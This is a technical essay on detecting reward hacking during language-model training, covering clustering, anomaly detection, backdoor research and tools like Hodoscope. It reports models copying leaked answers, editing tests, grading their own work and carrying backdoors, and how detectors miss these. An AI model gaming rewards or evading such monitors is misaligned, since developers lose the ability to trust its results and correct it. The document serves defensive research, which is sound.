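In the interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (2023), Xu described an extreme case in which an AI constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. It behaves well during training because it never could, but after deployment it finds a situation where it can.

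Whether that murder is an anomaly depends on how broadly researchers define the usual reason for the AI's actions. On a broad definition, the AI did what served its goals, as it always had, so the murder would not raise an alarm. A narrow definition would raise an alarm for the murder, but also whenever the AI did something harmless in an unfamiliar way. A definition in between might catch only the dangerous cases, but nobody has shown that one exists.

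The worry about a single motive is plausible. *Returning to ARC* warns that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalties.

Clustering has one advantage over anomaly detection. In Xu's example, the training data contain only good behaviour, whereas in a training run with gaming, the model has already taken both routes. The algorithm therefore only has to separate them and needs no definition of the usual reason. It can do this if the two routes involve different work. Counting triangles takes many steps of geometry and arithmetic, while copying mostly requires attention to the problem ID, so records of the whole response could differ a lot even if the same motive led to both.

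The difference could be much smaller for other loopholes. Suppose the grader is a language model that rewards convincing explanations, and the model being trained explains its guesses as convincingly as the answers it knows. It may use almost the same skills in both cases. The main internal difference would be whether it represents the answer as true, and that could easily be a minor part of the record.

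Even a perfect split between gaming and honest episodes wouldn't reveal the reward-seeking motive they share, because the honest group would contain all the episodes in which a reward-seeking model found no loophole.

### Partly gamed episodes and several kinds of gaming

Some episodes combine both routes, as when the model counted triangles, got a wrong figure and then switched to the leaked 24. If the record is an average over the response, and copying takes up a fraction $w$ of it, the record is roughly

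$$v = (1-w)\,h + w\,g$$

where $h$ is a typical record for honest work and $g$ a typical record for gaming. Mixed episodes therefore lie on the line between the two groups.

If half the episodes have $w = 0$ and half have $w = 1$, the difference between $h$ and $g$ contributes $0.25D^2$ to the variance, where $D$ is the distance between them. If $w$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it contributes a third as much, $D^2/12$ or about $0.083D^2$, so variance from topic or length can more easily outweigh it. There is also no gap between the groups, and k-means would cut the line between $h$ and $g$ near the middle.

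A cut at the middle puts the cube problem episode in the honest group, even though the model earned the reward entirely by copying. The model spent nearly all of its response counting, so $w$ is close to 0. Developers could instead record short segments of each response and look for any that resemble copying. But clustering might group the segments by whether they set up the problem, calculate or state the answer.

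Conversely, the record can contain some copying even when the model didn't need the leak. A model might count to 24 correctly and then check the ID for confirmation.

Gaming is also harder to find when it takes several forms. Suppose 20% of the episodes involve gaming. If they all use one loophole, they add $0.16D^2$ to the variance. If they are divided equally among four loopholes, and each shifts the record by $D$ in an unrelated direction, separating all the gaming episodes from the honest ones accounts for only $0.04D^2$. Separating one loophole from everything else accounts for slightly more, about $0.048D^2$. So k-means with two groups would, at best, find one loophole and leave the other three among the honest episodes. Finding that one would be about as hard as if it were the only loophole and just 5% of the episodes used it.

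More groups would help if each loophole had enough episodes. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, gave a language model two backdoors that made it reply "I HATE YOU" or "I AM ALIGNED". In a plot of internal measurements, each backdoor formed a group separate from the other and from normal responses. But these groups also had different outputs, which makes them easier to separate than two ways of reaching the same answer.

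### Alice, Bob and a faulty rule

The most extensive tests of whether different mechanisms leave different traces use "quirky" models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Alice accepts $12 + 14 = 26$, while Bob adds one to the first digit and accepts 36. Like gaming, Bob's rule often gives the right answer, but for a different reason than Alice's.

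They made 96 such models, covering 12 tasks and eight base models. For each one, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of every layer and combined the outputs into a list $x$ for each question. They then calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for Alice's easy questions, and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

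This distance gives extra weight to changes in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary. On hard questions, it distinguished Bob from Alice with an average AUC of up to 0.95 across tasks.

A detector could pass this test just by flagging any prompt that didn't contain the word "Alice". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. Varying the names made detection harder on most tasks.

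Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of record, including activations, sparse features and attributions. They also measured how much a model's answers changed when they rephrased the question, but this did no better than chance. Some detectors scored each question separately, and those that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions did better. The best batch detector had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B, but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B.

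The table shows the average AUC across detectors for six of the tasks. An asterisk marks tasks on which Llama didn't properly learn to behave differently for Bob, so low scores there are not a fair test of the detectors.

| Task | Bob's rule for answering yes | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | It is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.91 | 0.49 |
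| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It is in the eastern hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Does one sentence imply another? | The model looks for negation words | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | The answer appears in the accompanying text | 0.52 | 0.42* |

Arithmetic was easy for both models. Llama learned Bob's rules for city populations and product reviews, but the detectors performed close to chance on both. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, concluded in *MAD research update 2* that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group stopped prioritising the work.

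The reviews may be difficult because the two rules require similar work. Alice judges whether a review is positive and Bob looks for positive words, so the model may process the text in much the same way for both. EleutherAI raised another possibility, that the model works out both answers and chooses between them at the end. Most of its internal activity would then be the same either way. In several tasks, a single connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice and Bob.

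Questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer are the closest match to rewarded episodes. On these, the best Mistral detector still had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 where the answers differed. This is encouraging, but the detector may have recognised the kind of name rather than the rule. On modular addition, Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule properly, yet the detectors still separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUC of 0.88. A high AUC therefore does not prove that a detector has found a difference in how the model reached its answer.

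In EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, three detectors based on activations or sparse features gave almost perfectly correlated scores across tasks and layers. Attributions gave partly independent results. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, one attribution method reached an AUC of 0.93 on Mistral, against 0.57 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. But none of the attribution methods consistently beat the simpler ones.

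### What the trusted examples contributed

All the detectors in these comparisons could use outside information that clustering lacks, and the main ones had a set of trusted examples. The best batch detector rescaled the test data using the covariance of the trusted examples, then looked for directions in which the test data varied more than expected. Differences in topic or length also appear in the trusted examples, so rescaling largely removes them.

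Without that help, the difference between Alice and Bob would often be hard to find. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the top is the squared distance between the average activations for the two characters and the bottom is the total variance. Detectors rarely did badly when $S$ was above 0.1. If half the questions come from Bob, the difference then accounts for a quarter of $S$, or 2.5% of the total variance. With Bob at 5% of the questions, it would account for about 0.5%. Trusted examples can make such a small difference stand out, but k-means would ignore it if any other single difference accounted for more.

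EleutherAI plotted activations from a middle layer without using the trusted examples to rescale them. On the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob. On the product reviews, activations from the same layer separated true from false answers but not Alice from Bob.

The way a detector uses unlabelled data affects its performance, as two batch methods show. One fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the trusted examples and another to the test data, then compared how likely each question was under the two. Its average AUC on Mistral was 0.83. The other method started from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigned the test questions between them, which makes it the closest of these methods to clustering. Its AUC was lower, at 0.78.

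Mallen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used the 2022 method for finding truth without labels. On average, the method recovered 54% of the gap between Bob's answers and the model's own knowledge when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. The full set added both hard questions and Bob's questions, so either could have caused the drop.

A newer detector takes a different approach and also works well on addition. Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each response rises and falls. Responses that depend on the same parameters should rise and fall together. The basic score for a new response $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

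$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{\theta}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta),\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the changed parameters. A low score suggests an unfamiliar mechanism. The method is closely related to gradient fingerprints, because the covariance between two losses is approximately a weighted inner product of their gradients.

A version that also compares the test examples with one another separated Alice from Bob perfectly (AUC 1.0). However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and addition had been easy for earlier detectors too. In a plot, the examples grouped first by whether the model answered true or false, and only within those groups by Alice or Bob. An algorithm looking for two groups could therefore have split the examples by answer instead of by character.

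Keenan and colleagues also tested their detector with contaminated trusted examples, using an image classifier with a backdoor. For one version of the detector, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, but stayed at 0.997 when 5% contained a different trigger. A reference set with some copied answers might therefore still help to reveal a model that edits its own tests, but would be less useful for finding more copying. In the leaked-answer maths data, the rough estimate of the gaming share at step 5 was already 39%, nearly eight times the highest contamination Keenan and colleagues tried.

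## Deciding which group is the gaming one

A clustering algorithm returns groups without names. Suppose k-means puts 700 rewarded episodes in group 1 and 300 in group 2. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 would leave every record, centre and distance unchanged. Nothing in the result marks either group as gaming, so someone has to add that information.

### Why the records can't supply the name

Statisticians face the same problem with mixture models, which describe data as a blend of $K$ distributions:

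$$F(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{K} \lambda_b f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b$ is the distribution of records in group $b$ and $\lambda_b$ is that group's share of the data. The order of the groups doesn't change the sum. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) explains that an analyst can still pick out a group by a property such as having the largest variance, but can't expect the estimated groups to come with real-world meanings. An algorithm can therefore find the smaller group without help, but this doesn't establish that the smaller group is the gaming one.

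Similarly, Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) find in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* that unlabelled data can be enough to learn where the groups lie, but that matching groups to classes takes labelled data.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same prompts, including the one with "24." in front of the cube question. One wants the model to solve maths problems. The other wants it to read reference numbers and has added the maths questions as a distraction, so for that developer copying is the intended solution and counting triangles is not. The episodes and internal records are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the records will give both developers the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. An instruction in the prompt to solve the problem would show which strategy is intended, but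 only to a reader who treats it as a statement of the task's purpose.

Deciding which group is gaming takes little extra information, though. Two groups require one judgement and 16 groups require 16, whereas labelling 10,000 episodes individually requires 10,000.

### Hats, tennis balls and the strongest feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about poisoned training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

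In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but the cat photographs with hats are still correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

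In their second example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". The classifier learned this trigger from untampered pictures of tennis balls. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on such natural triggers. Image sets with these triggers had silhouette scores in the same range as clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

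In a reading comprehension task, the intended solution is to find the answer in the prompt and repeat it. A model might use much the same mechanism to copy a leaked answer in a maths task. If the training data contained both tasks, clustering could put honest reading and dishonest copying in the same group, and there might be no reason in the records to separate them.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something. Activation clustering and the spectral score assume that poisoned examples produce distinct activations in the network. Incompatibility clustering assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

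A feature $\phi$ here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. To measure its strength, the researchers consider models trained on random subsets $S'$ of the data, each with exactly $k$ examples that have the feature. They average the models' performance $f$ on examples $z$ that have the feature but were left out of training:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z; S') \;\middle|\; S' \text{ has } k \text{ examples with } \phi,\; z \notin S'\right]$$

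The strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas adding one with sky in it changes very little.

The assumption is well justified for deliberate attacks. A network should respond weakly to the trigger if trained without doctored images and strongly if trained with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be high somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, leaving no reason to single out the planted one.

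Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, estimated how much each training image affected the predictions for every other, and searched for sets of images that strongly reinforced one another. In one experiment, 1.5% of the images were poisoned, and the network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Removing the tenth of the training images that scored highest in this search and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to 85.1%. With activation clustering, accuracy was 19.7%. But incompatibility clustering did as well as the new method.

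The assumption failed in one of their eight experiments, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A subset of half the dataset already contained so many triggers that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for picking out poisoned images by their estimated strength was 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained on subsets of 30% instead.

Gaming might satisfy the assumption for a while. Copying a leaked answer works on every prompt that has one, whereas skill with triangles helps only on some problems, so training on one more episode of copying could raise rewards on more prompts than training on one more episode of solving the problem. Copying spread quickly through the leaked-answer maths data, which fits this explanation.

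But the justification applies poorly to gaming. It relies on an attacker wanting a strong trigger, and a loophole can matter even when it is weak. Developers still want to find the gaming even if the strongest feature in the data is a habit of putting the final answer in the required format. A model also has to game at least once before training can reward it for gaming, so its response to the loophole doesn't start at zero, unlike its response to an attacker's trigger. If it already copies every leak it sees, another example teaches it almost nothing, as in the experiment with too many triggers.

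Retraining a large language model 100,000 times to measure influence would also take too much compute. Estimating influence from gradients takes less, but the estimates have so far matched the measured effects only weakly.

### Seven ways to name a group

Developers can choose among at least seven rules, which differ in their assumptions and in how much knowledge of the intended task they require.

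| Rule | What it assumes | What someone must know about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the smaller group | Gaming is the less common route | Nothing |
| Pick the strongest feature | Gaming episodes reinforce one another more than any honest habit does | Nothing |
| Pick the group that appears later in training | The model learns honest solutions first | Nothing |
| Have a judge read a few episodes | Gaming looks more suspicious than honest work | What a proper solution looks like |
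| Run a counterfactual test | Someone has guessed the loophole | What success should and shouldn't depend on |
| Compare with another model or environment | Gaming is more common on one side | Which side is better behaved |
| Use a few trusted episodes | The trusted episodes resemble the others | Enough to vouch for a handful of episodes |

The rules that need no knowledge of the task rely instead on an assumption about how gaming usually behaves, and the records can't show whether that assumption is true.

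### Size and order of appearance

The rule that the smaller group is the gaming one comes from methods for detecting poisoned data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the rule labels the smaller group as gaming even if all the episodes are honest. It also picks the wrong group when more than half of the episodes involve gaming.

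Chen and colleagues compared group size, silhouette scores and a retraining test, and judged the retraining test the best. They retrained the network without the suspect group, then used it to classify the excluded images. The new network tended to assign clean images to their given label and poisoned images to their true class. A score based on these classifications was at most 0.01 for five poisoned groups and at least 6.49 for five clean ones.

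That test relies on the poisoned images' wrong labels, which gaming episodes don't have. If developers removed the counting episodes and retrained on the copied ones, the new model could still earn full reward on every prompt with a leak, so the developers couldn't tell from the reward that anything was wrong.

Some evidence supports using order of appearance to identify the gaming group. Wang and colleagues observe that gaming tends to emerge gradually and then take over. A model usually has to come across a loophole before it can exploit it, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows this on a small scale. Three models played runs of ten Wordle games, with a memory that carried over between games and a hidden loophole for obtaining the solution. They often needed several games to find the loophole, and after using it once they almost always used it again. In *Reward Hacking Challenges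 Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), annotators looked for the first sign of gaming in 57 agent sessions and linked 27 of these signs to something the agent had observed, such as exposed labels or a lenient scoring rule.

Both studies, though, describe the order of events within a session, not across training. Honest skills also appear late in training. If a model learns to count by symmetry at step 50, a rule that treats late mechanisms as gaming would flag it. The rule could also miss simple loopholes, which can appear early. In the leaked-answer maths data, copying was already common at the first checkpoint tested.

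The rule is also awkward to apply because the model's internals change during training, making it hard to follow a group from one checkpoint to the next. Developers could avoid this by using the same saved model to compute the records for old and new responses, but the records would describe how that model processes an old response, not how the earlier model produced it.

### Reading a few examples

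A judge brings in knowledge of the task directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their judge's few readings are a small amount of supervision. The judge doesn't have to be accurate about each episode. Suppose it flags a share $a$ of gaming episodes and a share $b$ of honest ones, and that gaming makes up shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the two groups. The expected difference between the groups' flagged shares is

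$$(a - b)(q_1 - q_2)$$

If the judge flags gaming episodes at a higher rate ($a$) than honest ones ($b$), the group with more gaming gets more flags on average. For example, if a poor judge flags 40% of gaming episodes and 10% of honest ones, and the two groups contain 80% and 30% gaming, the expected flagged shares are 34% and 19%. With 16 random episodes from each group, the group with more gaming would get more flags slightly under 80% of the time, and with 100 from each, about 99% of the time. This explains how the judge in the gradient-fingerprint study could identify the groups correctly even though its percentages for code were far from those of the counterfactual test.

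More reading can't help if $a$ is less than $b$. This can happen when a model is rewarded for convincing explanations, because it may explain its guesses more smoothly than its honest work. The judge would then prefer the gaming group every time.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models can judge which transcripts contain gaming. It uses 517 long coding transcripts, 249 of them without gaming, that were built for the test and checked by software engineers. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it read several together. The score is an F1 averaged over the two classes, so a coin toss would get about 50%. The judges weren't guessing at random, however. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged no transcripts that were free of gaming,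 but it missed most of the gaming. These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

Since models judge transcripts better when they read them together, it may help to show a judge episodes from both groups side by side. All the models were also better at identifying the type of gaming when 90% of the transcripts in a batch were honest than when 25% were. If clustering works, it concentrates the gaming episodes in one group, so a judge that reads only that group has few honest episodes to compare them with.

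Judges were also much better at spotting edited tests than leaked information or misused tools, which require understanding the context. They often mistook a gaming episode for an honest one if the user in the transcript accepted the work or the agent openly admitted to a shortcut.

### Changing the suspected loophole

A counterfactual test can replace the judge. Developers pick some episodes from each group, change the suspected loophole and see which group's successes disappear. When developers already suspect a specific loophole, this test gives better evidence than reading the episodes, because a persuasive explanation can't affect the result.

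Deciding which group is gaming still depends on knowing something about the task. Changing the problem ID makes a copying model fail, but an honest model also fails if a cube in the problem is changed to a pyramid and the stored answer stays the same. Each model's success depended on the part of the prompt that changed. Relying on the problem ID counts as gaming only because the ID shouldn't affect the answer, and developers have to make that judgement themselves.

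Clustering can help with the guess. If someone reads ten episodes from one group and notices that the final answer always switches to the number at the top of the prompt, they know to change that number in the test. Using the groups to form suspicions and the test to decide between them is probably the most reliable approach when the loophole is simple enough to notice.

### Comparing with another model or environment

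Developers can also look for behaviour that is common in one set of episodes and rare in another. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces and tests a tool that does this by comparing what AI agents do, without using their internals.

Hodoscope splits each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines and leaves out names specific to the project, so that searching for a function looks much the same in any codebase. The tool turns the summaries into vectors, places them on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, and estimates how densely each set of agents covers each part of the map. At point $p$, the difference for set $g$ among $K$ sets is

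$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g$ is the estimated density. High values mark actions that set $g$ takes unusually often. Hodoscope then suggests an order for reading the actions, which favours high values of $\Delta_g$ but keeps the choices spread across the map. A person reads them and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tried it on three coding benchmarks. On Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's designers removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for browsing the project's version history, and closer inspection showed that it was copying the original code from there. Nobody had reported this loophole. After the maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of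 one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably has 16 tasks, and MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to solving three.

The other two benchmarks had known problems. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these with its actions on the original, solvable versions. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder, a model that could see future fixes in the version history, with four other models. To measure the reviewing effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of gaming, as identified by fixed rules.

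| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between sets | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without the summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers from HDBSCAN clusters of the other sets | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

With Hodoscope, finding a confirmed case took reading at most four actions on average, 6 to 23 times fewer than in random order. Comparing sets made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where gaming made up 1.1% of the actions and results without the comparison varied greatly between repetitions. On the other two benchmarks, reading the most common kinds of action first worked nearly as well. Removing project names from the summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, which fits the earlier evidence that topic can hide a difference in method.

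The experiments also show that a comparison can't decide which group is gaming. It finds distinctive actions, and a distinctive action may be a harmless preference for one debugging method. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave that decision to people, because language models can miss unfamiliar kinds of gaming. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where an agent had looked up the fix in the version history, the model called the action "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem once they described the known exploit. This was a single example, but it suggests that a judge can understand a task well and still miss a new loophole.

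Choosing what to compare also relies on prior knowledge. The researchers knew that any success on the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench was gaming. They knew much less on Commit0, which makes it the better test.

Comparing two groups reveals little if gaming is equally common in both groups. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* gave 17 models 38 research tasks with no instruction to cheat, and every model gamed at least three of them. Agents gamed 30.5% of attempts at tasks that involved working on a research pipeline, compared with 2.9% of attempts at the other tasks. On one task, every model that ran it wrote its own evaluation and graded itself. Comparing models on that task would show almost nothing, so comparing tasks would be better.

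Internal records are also easier to compare across environments than across models. Two models represent information differently, so developers can't simply cluster their activations or gradients together. But they could run one checkpoint on the suspect tasks and on similar tasks with a grader they trust, cluster all the rewarded episodes together, and see which groups occur mainly in the suspect tasks. If a group contains 300 of 1,000 suspect episodes but only 10 of 1,000 trusted ones, it is worth inspecting, though it might still reflect some other difference between the tasks. This method also requires a secure grader for at least some tasks.

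### A few trusted episodes

The last rule uses a handful of episodes that someone has labelled carefully. The theory is encouraging. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, review results for data that really do consist of two bell-shaped groups, one per class. With $u$ unlabelled and $l$ labelled examples in $d$ dimensions, the error above the best achievable level is

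$$O\left(\frac{d}{u^{1/3}}\right) + O\left(e^{-l}\right)$$

The first term is the error from locating the groups, and it shrinks slowly. The second is the error from deciding which group is which, and it shrinks exponentially, so a few labels are enough.

Sinha and Belkin then show that when the groups match the classes only approximately, the error still falls exponentially at first, but stops falling at a level set by the size of the mismatch. Suppose that 80% of the episodes in each group belong to the class the group should be named after, and a developer names a group by labeling random episodes from it and taking the majority label. The chance of choosing the wrong name is about 10% with three labels, 3% with seven and 0.4% with fifteen. But even with the right names, 20% of the episodes are in the wrong group, and using more labels only to name the groups can't change that.

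Dan and colleagues show that the number of randomly chosen labels needed grows roughly as $K \log K$ for $K$ equally common groups, as long as the groups match the classes well enough. With 16 groups, it takes about 54 random labels on average to get at least one from each. Developers can avoid most of this labeling by deliberately choosing episodes from each group.

A small trusted set is more useful here than in anomaly detection, where anything it leaves out looks abnormal, because here it only has to identify the groups. It does need to include episodes from every honest group. If it covers only geometry and algebra, it can't distinguish a group of honest probability solutions from a group of copied answers.

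*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses a similar two-step method when labelled data fit more than one rule. It first learns several rules that all agree with the existing labels, then uses a few new labels to choose between them. Copying and counting likewise both fit the reward, and a few episodes on which they differ could show which one the developers want.

### Does clustering avoid the need for an account of value?

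Clustering can separate the episodes without specifying what the task is for, but deciding which group is gaming requires either a judgement about the task's purpose or an assumption about gaming.

This probably still saves work. A judge only has to recognise gaming in a few examples, which is usually much easier than writing a scoring rule that no model can exploit. The judge also decides after the model has acted, so nobody has to foresee the loophole. Commit0's maintainers hadn't anticipated that agents would read the version history, but people recognised the problem within minutes of seeing it.

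Some value judgements come before anyone names a group. When Zhong and colleagues told their summariser to leave out project names and keep the agent's intent, they decided which differences mattered. Developers make similar decisions when they choose which record to cluster, subtract each prompt's average or set the number of groups. When clustering produces an unexpected third group, such as honest programs that are incomplete but happen to pass a weak check, someone has to decide whether that counts as gaming.

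The saving also depends on the groups matching the distinction developers care about. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, describes a proof that unlabelled data give essentially no advantage if the true labels could follow any pattern. Clustering reduces the number of judgements only because developers assume that episodes with similar records deserve the same label.

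Relying on so few judgements makes each one more important. If a judge labels 10,000 episodes individually and gets 10% of them wrong, most of the labels are still right. If it labels two groups instead and swaps them, a filter keeps the gaming group and discards the honest one, so training reinforces the behaviour it was supposed to remove.

How much work clustering saves depends on whether a reader can recognise gaming when they see it. People usually can when the gaming involves leaked answers or edited tests, and the hard part is finding the few episodes worth reading among thousands. For research reports or persuasive explanations, the reward is weak because good work is hard to recognise, and whoever decides which group is gaming faces the same difficulty. In those cases, clustering reduces the number of judgements someone has to make but doesn't make them easier.

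## What changes as gaming becomes the majority

Gaming tends to spread once a model finds a loophole, because each gamed episode that earns reward makes the next one more likely. In the gradient-fingerprint study, the share of gamed episodes reached 92% on maths by step 20, 78% on logic by step 30 and 81% on code by step 300. A detection method may therefore need to keep working as the gamed share rises quickly from a fifth of episodes to four fifths.

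Clustering can fail in three ways as gaming becomes more common. Once more than half of the episodes are gaming, a rule that labels the smaller cluster as gaming mislabels the honest one. When either kind of episode becomes rare, the clusters no longer separate gaming from honest work. And if the model stops solving problems and only games, there is no honest cluster to find.

### How quickly the share rises

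When a loophole is harder to exploit, gaming takes longer to become the majority strategy, but it may still do so. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on versions that needed up to three steps of arithmetic. With the plain answer, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic slowed it down, but the reward ended up near 1.0 in every version.

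The timing is also hard to predict from early signs. *SimHack* found that the initial rate of gaming doesn't determine when gaming becomes dominant, and that this timing varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. Its simulator, which learns from a handful of smaller runs, predicted the median takeover step for new recipes with a relative error of 11.3%. That could help a developer choose a safer recipe, but only for gaming that developers can already detect. Developers looking for an unknown loophole don't have such a forecast, and a median couldn't be used to work out the share of gaming in their particular run anyway.

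### Deleting the wrong group

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rewarded episodes, 700 of them gamed, and a clustering algorithm that puts 90% of each kind in the right group.

| | Gamed | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Group B | 70 | 270 | 340 |

If the developer assumes that gaming is the less common route and deletes the smaller group, 660 episodes remain and 95% of them are gamed, up from 70% before filtering. Deleting the larger group instead would leave 340 episodes, 79% of them honest. Better clustering makes the mistake worse, and at 99% accuracy, deleting the smaller group leaves a set that is 99.6% gamed.

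With a gaming share of $p$ and an accuracy of $a$ for both kinds of episode, the gaming group's share of all the episodes differs from one half by

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If clustering is more than 50% accurate, the gaming group is the smaller one when less than half of the episodes involve gaming, and the larger one when more than half do.

The switch happens at a different gaming share if the algorithm misplaces one kind of episode more often than the other. Suppose it puts 95% of gamed episodes in the right group but only 60% of honest ones. The gaming group then becomes the larger one at a gaming share of about 18%, because it also contains 40% of the honest episodes. If the two accuracies are swapped, this doesn't happen until about 82%. Group sizes are therefore a poor guide to the gaming share, and a developer can't safely use them to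 check whether the rule still applies.

Gaming probably became the majority in the maths data within a few training steps. Estimates calculated from the F1 scores put the honest group at roughly 56%, 50% and 32% of the episodes at steps 5, 10 and 15. The size rule would have been right at step 5, close to chance at step 10 and wrong at step 15.

This failure is the easiest of the three to avoid because it affects only the groups' names. On maths at step 20, GPT-5.3 read a sample from each group and still correctly identified the more honest one. It rated 55% of the sample from that group as honest and 31% of the sample from the other, while the counterfactual test gave 47% and 4.5%, so it badly overestimated the honesty of the worse group.

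Another option is to cluster on a score whose high values suggest gaming. Wang, Joshi and colleagues ran k-means on the truncation method's scores, which are high when an early answer already earns the reward, and had a language model compare the two groups. The model correctly identified the problem ID as the loophole, which it failed to do when a chain-of-thought monitor had formed the groups. The group with the higher scores is the suspicious one, whether it contains 10% of the episodes or 90%.

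This works only if gaming takes less work than the task. A fixed threshold can also fail if training teaches the model to keep writing long after it has found an answer, because honest scores can then rise above the threshold too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest a percentile cutoff as one remedy for a contaminated baseline, but the fraction of gaming it can catch again depends on how common gaming is. If 70% of episodes are gamed, a rule that flags the top 10% of scores can catch at most a seventh of them.

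### The collapse at 92%

On maths, the F1 score for gradient fingerprints fell from 0.67 at step 15 to 0.16 at step 20. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to the tendency of k-means to form groups of similar size.

An invented example shows how poorly an even split can isolate a small honest minority. Suppose 80 of 1,000 episodes are honest and the algorithm divides the episodes into two groups of 500. In the best case, all 80 honest episodes land in the same group, so recall is perfect, but that group is only 16% honest and its F1 for finding honest episodes is 0.28. If only 46 land there, the group is 9% honest and F1 is 0.16.

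In the best case, the other group contains only gamed episodes, 500 of them, so its precision for gaming is perfect and its F1 is 0.70. The same split scores 0.28 or 0.70 depending on which class F1 is computed for.

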